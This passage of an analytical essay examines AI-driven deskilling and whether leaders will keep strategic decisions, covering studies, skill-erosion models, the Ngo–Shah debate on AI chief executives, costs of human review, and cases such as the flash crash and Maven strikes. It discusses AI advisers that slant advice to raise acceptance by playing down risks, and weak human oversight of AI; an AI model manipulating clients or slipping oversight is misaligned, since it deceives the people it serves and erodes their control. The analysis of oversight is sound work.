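Neither group's results changed significantly after AI, once adjusted for differences between patients. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI also did not help these doctors find more polyps, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill.

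Researchers tested the Polish doctors without AI while they were still using it in some examinations, and the Norwegian doctors after they had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a "reassuring signal", although doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. Together, the studies make a temporary loss plausible and give little support to a permanent one among experienced doctors.

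### People who learn with AI

The evidence that AI can prevent people from learning a skill is stronger, because researchers randomly assigned learners to work with or without it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. All then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

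The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15% of the marks (the paper gives 17%). It did not finish significantly faster, because some participants spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The gap was largest in debugging, or finding out why code fails. The group without AI had met more errors and had to resolve them alone. Both researchers did this work at or with Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, so the finding runs against the company's commercial interest.

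Quiz scores varied with how people used the assistant. Four participants who let it write all their code averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. Two who had it write code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and because participants chose their own methods, more motivated learners may have asked better questions.

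Bastani and colleagues tested whether the design of an AI service affects how well students learn. In a randomised trial at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 students practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some used only books and notes, some had a version of GPT-4 that resembled ChatGPT, and others had a version with safeguards for learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports that the ordinary version raised grades during practice by 48% and the safeguarded one by 127%. When students later worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary version got grades 17% lower than those who had practised without it. The safeguards largely removed this harm.

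AI can also teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) compared 274 learners who received hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no help. Only the learners with ChatGPT's hints gained significantly more than those with no help. AI's effect on learning therefore depends on whether it gives students an answer or helps them find one.

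Ordinary assistants usually give the answer, which may affect users' effort as well as their knowledge. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 participants in which people who had used AI later did worse without it and were more likely to give up. Recovering a lost skill requires working through a period of poor results, so lower persistence could also slow recovery.

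### Two stable outcomes

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a population in which people choose whether to work with AI while their skills change. Each person has a skill *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the value of their unaided work. Work with AI is worth *b*, whoever does it. Skill grows with unaided work and shrinks with AI use:

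d*s*/d*t* = λ(1 − *s*) without AI, and d*s*/d*t* = −λ*s* with AI.

At a rate *r*, each person looks at a randomly chosen other person and may copy their choice. The chance of copying is one half if both earn the same, and higher if the other person earns more. Let *x* be the share of people who use AI and *m* the average skill of those who do not. Then

d*x*/d*t* = *r*β*x*(1 − *x*)(*b* − *m*),

where β measures how strongly earnings affect copying. AI therefore spreads when work with it is worth more than the average unaided work.

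A population of experts has *m* = 1, so it adopts AI only if *b* is above 1. Going back requires a much lower *b*. Someone who gives up AI after long use starts with almost no skill, reaches 1 − e^(−λ*t*) after time *t*, and may return to AI at any moment. If earnings have little effect on copying, people go back to AI at a rate of *r*/2, and their average skill while they work unaided is

θ = λ/(λ + *r*/2).

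Unaided work spreads only if *b* is below θ, because otherwise each person who gives up AI persuades, on average, fewer than one other person to do the same before returning to AI. When *b* is between θ and 1, a population keeps working the way it started, whether as experts without AI or as AI users.

Suppose people reconsider once a week (*r* = 1) and skills adjust over about five weeks (λ = 0.2). Then θ is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. If work with AI is worth 0.6, someone who gives it up needs 4.6 weeks of practice before their own work is worth more, but the average attempt lasts two weeks. Everyone keeps using AI and earns 0.6, although each could earn 1 if they had kept their skills.

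A temporary advantage for AI can move a population from working mostly unaided to using AI. Lambiotte simulated people who mostly worked unaided, with *b* at 0.6, and made 2% of choices random so that some people would always try the alternative. Raising *b* to 1.2 for 15 weeks, as a period of low prices might, had no lasting effect. When the increase lasted 17 weeks, every simulated population was still using AI long after *b* had fallen back to 0.6.

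Average skill alone does not determine whether a population ends up using AI or returns to unaided work. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 people use AI, and that 600 of the 1,000 are fully skilled and the rest have no skill. Lambiotte's results imply that the population will return to unaided work if all 300 unaided workers are skilled, but that everyone will end up using AI if only 90 of them are. Average skill is 0.6 in both cases. The outcomes differ because people compare AI with the unaided work they can see, and an expert who uses AI produces the same work as a novice who does. That expert's skill also fades before it can be of use. A cut-off based on average skill alone still predicted the outcome of 81% to 97% of simulations, depending on the setting. Equations that tracked AI users and unaided workers separately, including how widely skill varied among unaided workers, predicted 93% to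 98%.

The two stable outcomes come from the structure of the model, and they also appeared with other rules for copying. Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, so the numbers are not estimates. Five weeks is a short time to lose or regain a professional skill. With 50 weeks, θ falls to about 0.04 if people reconsider every week, but it is 0.51 if they reconsider every six months, because a longer commitment to unaided work gives them more time to become good at it. The population can instead settle on a mixture of both kinds of work if work done with AI becomes so similar that it loses value as more people use AI.

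People in Lambiotte's model never look ahead, whereas a real firm could foresee the loss of skill and pay for training. In the model, faster relearning makes a return easier. Slower forgetting does not change the threshold for return, but it means a temporary advantage must last longer to lock people in.

### A threshold and a practice quota

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach a more alarming conclusion with a related model. *H* is human capability, *D* the share of work people delegate to AI and *K* the capability of the AI, all between 0 and 1:

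d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

d*D*/d*t* = *D*(1 − *D*)[γ(*K* − *H*) + δ*D*]

In the first equation, people learn at rate α from the work they still do and forget at rate β as they delegate. They learn slowly when they know little, but a small constant ε (0.01) lets them start learning again even if they know nothing. In the second, delegation grows when AI is more capable than people (γ) and when others delegate (δ). Better AI can therefore start a loop in which people delegate more, practise less, fall further behind the AI and delegate more again.

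Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with different values of *K*. Average human capability stayed above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 when *K* was 0.85 and to 0.16 when it was 0.90. They place the threshold near 0.85, and it stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied the other parameters. The name comes from ecology, where a richer food supply for prey can destabilise both the prey and its predators.

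The threshold depends heavily on how Park and colleagues set up the simulation. In the equations, a fully skilled population that delegates nothing is stable for any *K* below 1. The simulated population collapses at a lower *K* because random variation pushes people into dependence. The simulated people also start with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate a tenth of their work. Since AI that is more capable than people encourages delegation, a threshold slightly above 0.8 may partly reflect that starting point. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis derived from the model.

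It is also unclear where present AI stands on this scale. Park and colleagues divide AI scores on four exam-style tests by human scores, which gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in 2025, values they treat as upper bounds. On the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, the much newer Claude Fable 5.2 matched professionals only 41% of the time. The two measures are not equivalent, but the same AI could be above the threshold on one and below it on the other.

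Park and colleagues also overstate how slow recovery would be. They write that people who had lost all capability would need about 2,000 time units without AI to reach 0.5, and that a society might need centuries. Their first equation gives about 92 time units with their baseline values.

Their best-known proposal is for people to do 20% of their tasks without AI, for example by working without it one day in a five-day week. The table gives average capability at the end of simulations in which *K* is 0.9.

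| Share of tasks done unaided by rule | Human capability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The 20% rule nearly doubles capability but leaves it well below 0.5, the threshold Park and colleagues use for resilience. Only the 40% rule reaches that threshold. The simulations suggest that more practice helps, but not that 20% is enough.

The right share depends on how quickly people learn and forget. If an organisation holds delegation at *D*, learning and forgetting balance when capability is roughly

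*H* = 1 − (β/α) × *D*/(1 − *D*).

At 20% practice, *D*/(1 − *D*) is 4. Park and colleagues matched their model to the Polish colonoscopy study with α = 1 and β = 0.02 per week, which gives a capability of 0.92. When they fitted it to school mathematics results from 15 countries, they got α = 0.013 and β = 0.004. With these values, 20% practice preserves a capability of only about 0.04, once ε is included. Neither set of values is a reliable guide to the effects of AI, because the first assumes α instead of estimating it and the second uses the spread of the internet to explain changes in test scores.

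The case for some unaided practice doesn't depend on this model. The US Federal Aviation Administration recommends that pilots fly manually during quieter parts of a flight. In research cited by Park and colleagues, pilots kept their manual skills well but lost some of the thinking skills that automation had taken over, so practice should include making decisions as well as handling the controls. But practice costs money: if the invented insurer's staff judged 20% of its 300,000 claims at an extra $20 each, it would pay $1.2 million a year that its rivals did not.

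### From individual skills to a society's

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a gap in the evidence on how AI affects learning. Controlled studies measure whether people learn, but not at the scale of current AI use. Usage data cover that scale, but they record what people do with AI, not what they could do without it. A trial that finds lower scores after an hour with AI therefore does not show that a society is losing a skill, and the paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale.

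A society needs only some of its members to keep a skill, and it can take steps to make sure enough of them do. For example, schools can hold exams without AI, and hospitals can train doctors on simulators.

A profession can also lose a skill that none of its members forget, if newcomers don't learn it. Suppose every member can work unaided at first, people stay for 40 years, and one member in 40 retires each year. If only 20% of their replacements learn to work unaided, the share of members who can do so falls by two percentage points a year, to 80% after ten years, 60% after 20 and 20% after 40. The loss is hard to notice while experienced staff remain. Reversing it would be slow, because new training would also reach only one member in 40 each year unless the profession retrained people in mid-career.

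Fewer entry-level jobs could have the same effect. The lower employment among young Americans in AI-exposed occupations could mean that fewer of them become senior staff later, though it might not if they learn the same skills in other jobs.

Regular tests without AI would help settle the question. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose measuring the change in people's unaided performance between two tests, divided by the time between them. They have tried this only in a simulation. For a whole profession, testers would also need to report newcomers' results separately, since the average could stay high for a decade after training had stopped working.

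### Relearning, obsolete skills and new ones

Experiments on memory since the 1880s have found that people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, accept this but argue that in urgent work the delay itself is a failure. A pilot whose automation fails cannot spend a week practising. Most office work can wait longer, so fast relearning is a good reason to expect many organisations to recover. In Lambiotte's model, doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold for return from 0.32 to 0.49. But fast relearning doesn't help people who learned the job with AI and never had the skill.

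Many skills are also not worth keeping. Few people need to extract a square root by hand, for example. Losing a skill adds little to dependence on an AI service unless people need that skill to check the service, replace it or decide when to stop using it. Memorising the exact commands of a software library may no longer be necessary for any of these purposes. Debugging is harder to dismiss because people use it to find errors in AI-written code, and it was the skill that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's trial.

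Margondai and colleagues argue that AI differs from calculators because it replaces judgement as well as single operations, and because companies often design it to keep people using it. The first difference matters more for recovery, because people who have handed over their judgement may not notice an absurd answer, as someone using a calculator still can.

AI may also lead people to acquire new skills. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (Chen, Sun and Yuan, 2026) studied 14 million job advertisements by Chinese listed companies from 2018 to 2022. Firms that adopted AI asked for a wider range of skills, including some that official occupational standards did not list until 2022. This is evidence that AI does not only remove skills from work. However, the data mostly predate ChatGPT, and job advertisements show what employers want, not what their staff can do. New skills would also help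 a firm manage without AI only if they help people do the old task. For example, an insurer whose staff are excellent at supervising AI may still have nobody who can assess a claim.

Park and colleagues tested this objection by adding a second skill to their model. Total capability rose slightly when AI took over one skill and people spent the time they saved on the other, but both skills declined when AI could do both. The decline follows from the assumption that people delegate whatever AI does better, so it is weak evidence about whether people would find a third skill to learn.

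### AI that rarely fails

If AI services become more reliable, organisations will need their fallback less often, which is a serious argument against maintaining it. But greater reliability encourages organisations to cut the fallback further, which makes the remaining failures worse. In Park and colleagues' simulations, people kept more skill when AI was sometimes unavailable. With *K* at 0.9, capability was 0.127 with an AI that never failed and 0.346 with one that was unavailable a quarter of the time. Deliberate practice would be a less disruptive way to maintain skill.

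Greater reliability makes an organisation safer only if the chance of failure falls by a larger factor than the harm from each failure grows. At the call centre, dismissing staff made a permanent withdrawal almost 36 times as costly. If the AI provider became ten times less likely to withdraw, the expected loss would still be about 3.6 times as high as before the dismissals. A short outage became only 5.5 times as costly, so making outages ten times less likely would more than offset the increase.

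Reliability also doesn't help people who want to stop using a service that works. A court might decide that judges should write their own rulings again, or a city might want its own planners after a decade of AI advice. Either change would take years if few people knew how to do the work. Margondai and colleagues suggest, as a theoretical prediction, that people may eventually experience their dependence as a preference, so that the main obstacle to change becomes political. But a preference for AI could also be a sensible judgement that it does the job better. The two are hard to tell apart once nobody can do the work well enough to provide a comparison.

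## Whether leaders will hand strategic decisions to AI

Even when an insurer's staff can no longer assess claims, its directors still decide which risks to cover. The fourth premise of the argument that competition leads to dependence is that AI will come to make, or at least steer, such decisions too. Drexler expects competition to push people into handing over many tactical decisions, which are choices within a fixed plan, often made under time pressure, such as whether to pay a claim. But he thinks leaders will keep direction-setting decisions, which fix aims or close off long-run options, such as whether to stop insuring homes near the coast.

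### Drexler's case for human choice

In section 27 of his report, Drexler first argues that competition favours letting AI make decisions when it decides faster than people and at least as well. A computer can steer a vehicle or launch a defensive missile faster than a person can react, and a high-frequency trader who waited for human approval would lose money to rivals who didn't.

Quality matters more than speed in strategy, because a strategic plan guides action over a long period. Drexler gives the example of US nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades but which allows for an overwhelming counterstrike at very short notice. People can develop a strategy slowly and still respond quickly if they decide on the response in advance.

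AI might also make better strategic choices than people do, but Drexler argues that leaders could still make the decisions, because a system able to make excellent decisions can instead suggest excellent options, each with its expected costs, benefits and risks. He wants these options to be Pareto-optimal, meaning no available alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. A city might then choose between a cheap bus network and an expensive tram line based on its residents' preferences, which the AI would not need to know in advance.

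A leader under time pressure could scan such a menu and "make a quick, gut choice". Drexler expects few surprises that require a completely new strategy faster than any person could approve one, especially if leaders have already been planning with very good advice.

Unless leaders are confident that AI will consistently choose what people want, handing it increasingly important decisions adds risk and brings less and less benefit. Drexler therefore predicts that senior decision makers will keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged", perhaps by more powerful people who have stopped trusting them.

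The point about options is hard to dispute, since the options given to a leader can include whatever the AI would have chosen. But the leader still has to recognise it as the best choice. The point about authority is weaker, because it concerns what leaders want, and competition often makes people do things they don't want to do. Both accountancy firms, for example, would have preferred to wait. Drexler's conclusion therefore depends on how much a leader loses by insisting on making the choice.

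### The redundant chief executive

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo argued that if a chief executive cannot improve on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's execution of it, the company no longer has a reason to employ a chief executive. The separate services would then merge into one system that makes decisions and acts on them, possibly with a goal as open-ended as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

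The exception in Drexler's prediction already covers this case. A company's board is more powerful than its chief executive, so it can replace an executive who wants to stay.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had summarized Drexler's report, replied to Ngo in a comment on the post. Shah agreed that people would hand over tactical decisions that need a quick response, but he weakly expected them to stay involved in nearly all important decisions, at least until problems such as cancer and global poverty had been solved. He compared this to how he uses Google Maps, whose directions he almost always follows after checking that they don't lead onto a closed road. Shah also considered the objection that companies run by AI would outcompete the rest. He thought human review would not slow a company much, because the AI adviser would do most of the thinking and the human would only check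 that the result made sense.

Ngo replied that this was equivalent to the AI acting on its own while a human stood ready to stop it, with the AI in the role of a present-day chief executive and the human in the role of the board. Shah answered that people have significant control over chief executives compared with what they would have over a superintelligent AI with a long-term goal.

By this stage, the disagreement was less about who would make the decisions than about how much control a board has. A board can dismiss a chief executive or block a merger, but it gets much of its information from the executive it is supposed to supervise. It can check that information with the help of auditors, rival companies' published results and members who have run companies. A board that supervised an AI would need similar ways to check the AI's reports.

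The computer engineer Wei Dai raised another difficulty in a comment on Shah's summary. An AI that plans strategy for people has to explain its plans to them. A company that wanted to save time could remove that step, and human choice with it, by training the AI to write plans for other machines to carry out directly.

### The cost of a two-day review

The time saved by skipping review matters much more in some businesses than in others. Suppose two firms, A and B, buy identical AI advisers. A follows each recommendation at once, while B's directors take two days to review it. A good new strategy earns $100,000 a day more than the one it replaces, until conditions change and the adviser recommends another.

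If conditions change every 90 days, B misses two days, or 2.2%, of the extra profit in each cycle. If they change every day, each strategy is out of date before B approves it, and B gets no extra profit.

Review also has a benefit, because it can catch mistakes. Let *q* be the share of recommendations that are mistakes, *v* the daily gain from a good strategy, *h* the daily loss from a bad one, *T* the number of days between recommendations, and *d* the number of days a review takes. Assume that B's directors catch every mistake and keep the old strategy when they do. Over one cycle, A earns *T*[(1 − *q*)*v* − *qh*] more than it would with the old strategy, and B earns (*T* − *d*)(1 − *q*)*v* more, as long as *d* is no longer than *T*. B therefore does better than A when

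*d*/*T* < *qh*/[(1 − *q*)*v*].

If one recommendation in 20 is a mistake that loses $500,000 a day until the next recommendation replaces it, the right-hand side is about 0.26. Review then pays for itself if it takes less than 26% of the cycle, so a two-day review pays for itself when the cycle is longer than about 7.6 days.

The table gives each firm's average daily gain over the outdated strategy, first with this adviser and then with one that makes a mistake only once in 1,000 recommendations.

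| | New strategy every 90 days | New strategy every day |
|---|---|---|
| **A, mistakes 1 in 20** | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| **B, mistakes 1 in 20** | $92,900 | $0 |
| **A, mistakes 1 in 1,000** | $99,400 | $99,400 |
| **B, mistakes 1 in 1,000** | $97,700 | $0 |

With the better adviser and a 90-day cycle, B's directors now cost the firm more than they add. To break even, they would have to finish each review in about 11 hours. Ngo is right about that, but Shah is right that keeping the directors costs very little, since B earns only 1.7% less than A. Many owners would accept that to protect against a rare disaster. Even if each review also delayed all later decisions, and B renewed its strategy every 92 days instead of every 90, the difference would build up slowly. If each renewal made a firm 5% more productive, A would be about 4% ahead after ten years.

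On a one-day cycle, B cannot compete if its directors review every choice. Drexler would have them approve a rule in advance. For example, they could let the AI change prices every day within 10% of a target that they review every quarter. That makes the daily choices tactical and leaves strategy with the directors, provided they foresee the situations the rule has to cover. Drexler would also let approved strategies include "great flexibility under extraordinary circumstances". But this gives AI the most freedom in situations nobody foresaw, when people may most want to decide for themselves.

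Competition can also make firms change strategy more often. If A starts changing its strategy every week, B's strategy goes out of date sooner, and the same two-day review puts B at a greater disadvantage. Drexler's claim that strategy is slow is therefore most likely to hold where something other than rivalry limits how fast firms can act. A power station, for example, takes years to build however quickly the owner's competitors decide. The claim is less likely to hold for prices, advertising or software, where each firm's speed affects how quickly the others have to respond.

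### Whether the chooser can judge the options

The example assumed that B's directors would catch every mistake. To do that, real directors would have to forecast what each option would lead to and compare the results. In 2026, AI became about as good at forecasting as some of the best human forecasters.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests between professional forecasters and AI systems. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals in the summer contest still finished above every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question, so a leader with an average bot would get much worse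 forecasts than one with the best.

The Metaculus Cup is open to people and machines. On 20 August a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). AI systems finished first and second in September, according to the AFP article *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). De Neufville had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he works with a company that makes an AI forecaster.

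A third comparison uses ForecastBench, a test that includes superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* appeared in July. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, disputes what the test measures on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, because forecasters received the current market price. By 11 August ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and none had beaten that price once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The best AI system and the median superforecaster came closest. On these questions, a forecaster can do well by staying near a price that other people have worked out, so equal scores are weaker evidence of equal judgement.

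Some people who build AI forecasters say their systems beat the markets. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports one founder's claim that his system turned $35 into $2 million on the betting site Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes such accounts, but founders have something to sell, and those whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it.

Few chief executives or ministers forecast as well as the professionals at Metaculus. A leader who overrules a top AI system's forecast on instinct alone is probably making the forecast worse. This supports Ngo's premise that a chief executive may be unable to improve on AI advice, at least for questions like those in the contests. A typical question in the spring was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and the answer was known within months. But a strategic choice requires a forecast for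 each option, and nobody finds out what the rejected options would have led to.

It would also take a long time to find out whether a particular leader's judgment adds anything to the AI's. Suppose an AI adviser is right about 80% of strategic choices and the chief executive is right about 70%. A standard statistical test needs around 120 decisions to detect that difference with reasonable reliability, which takes 29 years at one decision every 90 days and four months at one a day. The slow decisions that leave the most time for human review therefore provide the least evidence of whether the review helps. This makes it harder for a board to conclude that its chief executive is redundant, and for the chief executive to know when to defer to the AI.

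Leaders can contribute to a decision even when an AI forecasts better than they do. An AI might correctly predict that closing a factory would raise profits by 3% and leave 900 people in a small town out of work. However accurate that forecast is, whether to close the factory depends on how much the owners care about the town. Drexler's menu of options leaves that judgement to people, but a leader who sees three options doesn't know what else the AI considered. A second AI adviser could propose its own options and criticise the first adviser's, as Drexler suggests elsewhere in his report, though this helps less if both run on the same model.

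### The attention of the reviewer

Checking advice that is nearly always right is also dull work. *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (Kahn, 2025) reports that AI was outperforming some professionals and argues that the humans are often the weak point when people and AI work together. Article 14 of the EU AI Act nevertheless requires human oversight to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth says the Act does not ensure that the people involved have the skill, attention or motivation to provide that oversight. He adds that the same reviewer can, within a single day, have too much to check and then so little to do that they stop paying attention.

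B's directors would probably have the second problem. With the better adviser making four recommendations a year, they could expect to see about one mistake every 250 years. They would be unlikely to still read the recommendations carefully after ten years.

A famous case of successful review came in 1983, when the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning system's report of incoming American missiles was false. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) cites the case to warn against assuming that anyone placed near a complex system can oversee it. Petrov had only minutes to decide, so his case gives some support to Drexler's view that a quick choice can be a good one. But he had his own reasons to doubt the report. It showed only a handful of missiles, an unlikely way to start a nuclear war, and ground radar did not confirm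 the attack. A leader who knows only what the AI adviser has reported would have no such grounds for doubt.

### Advice designed to be accepted

Advisers may also try to influence the choice. Drexler explains in section 25 how developers could avoid this. Suppose a client gains *V* by following some advice and *V*₀ by ignoring it, and follows it with probability *p*. If developers train the adviser to produce the best actual result, its score is

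*pV* + (1 − *p*)*V*₀.

When *V* is greater than *V*₀, the adviser can raise this score by raising *p*, which it might do by playing down the risks. With *V* = 10 and *V*₀ = 4, an honest account that persuades half of clients scores 7, while a slanted one that persuades 90% of them scores 9.4. Developers can instead score the adviser on what the result would be if the client followed the advice. That score is *V*, which is 10 in both cases and doesn't depend on *p*, so the adviser gains nothing by manipulating the client.

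This only works if developers can measure *V*. They can observe the result when a client follows the advice, but have to estimate it when the client doesn't. Client satisfaction and subscription renewals are easier to measure, but using them instead restores the incentive to please clients. This incentive is why Drexler warned about advisers that compete on appeal. He expected that competition without effective counter-pressure would often favour AI that strongly manipulates people's choices, and thought it already did in 2019.

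In section 27, Drexler argues that leaders stay in control because they choose among options that need not be designed to steer them, and he refers back to section 25 for how to produce such options. But he ends section 25 by warning that the market may well reward advisers that steer people, which is a problem for his argument about strategy. A chief executive could make every decision in person and still regularly choose what an adviser had made attractive.

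Buyers of strategic advice are better able than most consumers to judge what they are buying. They are few and rich, and they can pay for independent tests or hire a second adviser. They also have long experience of human consultants who tell clients what they want to hear. But the results of strategic advice arrive slowly, so a flattering adviser may keep its client for years.

### Automated trading and the crash of 2010

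Traders handed tactical decisions to computers long before the current generation of AI. On 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash, US share prices fell by several percent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. The two US market regulators reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. That afternoon, a large fund started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion (bets on the future level of a share index). The fund set a target selling rate of 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price.

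High-frequency traders' programs bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to each other. This raised the number of trades, so the fund's program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours. The futures price stopped falling after the exchange automatically halted trading for five seconds. People still dispute how much high-frequency trading contributed to the crash and how much it helped prices recover.

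In this case people kept the strategic decision, because the fund's managers decided what to sell and how. The crash shows a weakness in Drexler's proposal that people approve a rule in advance and let computers carry it out. The managers' rule contained no price limit, and once the program was running, events moved too fast for anyone to reconsider. The exchange's automatic pause did more good than a person watching a screen could have. The pause lasted five seconds, which is too short for anyone to review a market, so human judgement did not end the fall.

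People still controlled the response. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, and over the following months regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. Drexler expects this division of labour, with machines making fast decisions and people revising the rules. It worked in this case partly because bad trades can be cancelled.

### Maven and the war with Iran

A military strike can't be undone. In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's Maven platform helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

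Why the school was hit is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

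Amodei's statement that a human makes the final decision leaves open how much judgement that human exercises. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, so a single team approving them all could have done little more than glance at each one. Twenty teams working around the clock would have had almost half an hour per target, and planners may have studied many of the targets for months before the war. It would help to know how long reviewers spent on each target, how many they rejected, and what information they had from outside Maven. If the reports of outdated intelligence are correct, even a careful reviewer who saw only that intelligence might have approved the strike.

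The dispute is about how US forces chose their targets, not who decided to go to war, so the case doesn't show that AI made a direction-setting decision. But it shows that tactical decisions can have strategic effects. The deaths of 120 children can change what an enemy will accept and what allies will support, and a thousand strikes in one day leave leaders less time to stop and negotiate. The officers who approved targets were also choosing quickly among options that a system had helped prepare. Drexler recommends something close to this for leaders under time pressure, but he assumes that the options are excellent.

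The US Congress has passed a law calling for humans to stay in the loop on decisions about nuclear weapons. This fits Drexler's prediction that leaders will keep authority over strategic decisions, although in a crisis the president might have only minutes to judge a warning.

### Ministers and legislators

Politicians have also started to ask AI for advice. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he used AI services quite often, if only to get a second opinion. Earlier that year, *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, through a freedom of information request. Kyle had asked, among other things, why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

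Neither politician handed over a decision. They asked for a second opinion, as Drexler recommends, which may well have improved their judgement. The main concern would be that many politicians ask the same few models and get similar answers. Kyle's records were unusual because the public could read them. Voters usually cannot tell whether a minister used AI advice to test an opinion or to form one.

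In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT write a bill to stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously, and Rosário revealed ChatGPT's role only afterwards. The councillors could have rejected or amended the bill, and it was simple enough for any of them to judge. They might have passed it even if they had known. But they had no reason to check it for the typical errors of a language model, because they believed a colleague had written it.

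Albania's government has come closest to announcing a transfer of authority. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement, and said it would gradually take over decisions on government contracts. His stated aim was to prevent corruption, which is a serious argument for delegation because officials who can choose freely can also take bribes. But choosing the winner of a contract under published criteria is a tactical decision. Someone still has to decide what to buy and which criteria to use, and a corrupt official could try to influence the result at that stage. Rama's announcement also doesn't show how many decisions the system has made.

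These examples are consistent with Drexler's prediction that senior leaders will keep their authority, but they can't confirm it, because most date from 2023 to 2025, when AI was much weaker and politicians had less to gain by deferring to it. Politicians have more reason to listen to an AI that can match professional forecasters.

### Choosing what AI researchers work on

AI companies are probably where Ngo's argument applies best. Much of their work consists of experiments whose results are measurable and often arrive quickly. If each experiment takes a day and depends on the result of the one before, 30 experiments take 30 days. A two-day review after each would increase that to 90 days, which a company in a close race would be very unlikely to accept.

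Drexler's model of automated research gives AI some of the work of choosing what to study, though it doesn't call for AI to make strategic decisions. Feedback from the people who guide the research helps to train the systems that allocate resources among projects. Whether those systems make tactical choices or set the direction of research depends on how much the objectives leave open.

Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 experiments and ranks them by how much each should improve a test score within a week. Staff approve the top 50. Thirty of the proposals are about whether future models will stay under control, but none reaches the top 50 because they have no quick effect on the score. The company has in effect stopped its safety research, although nobody decided to and staff approved every experiment that ran. Its leaders could fix this in an afternoon by reserving ten of the 50 places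 for safety, but only if they noticed that the ranking had left it out. The change would displace ten other experiments and would not slow the rest.

Drexler suggests that AI could help with this too. Discussing medical research, he describes systems that explain what a proposal would mean for people and predict their concerns to direct reviewers' limited attention. Such a tool could have flagged the missing safety experiments. It would also influence what the leaders saw, so they would need to occasionally check a random sample of the rejected proposals.

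There is little public evidence of how far AI already chooses research directions inside these companies. People still appear to make the largest decisions, such as OpenAI's pause in training in August 2026. Decisions about large training runs take weeks or months to carry out, so a review of a few days adds little delay, much as in the 90-day example.

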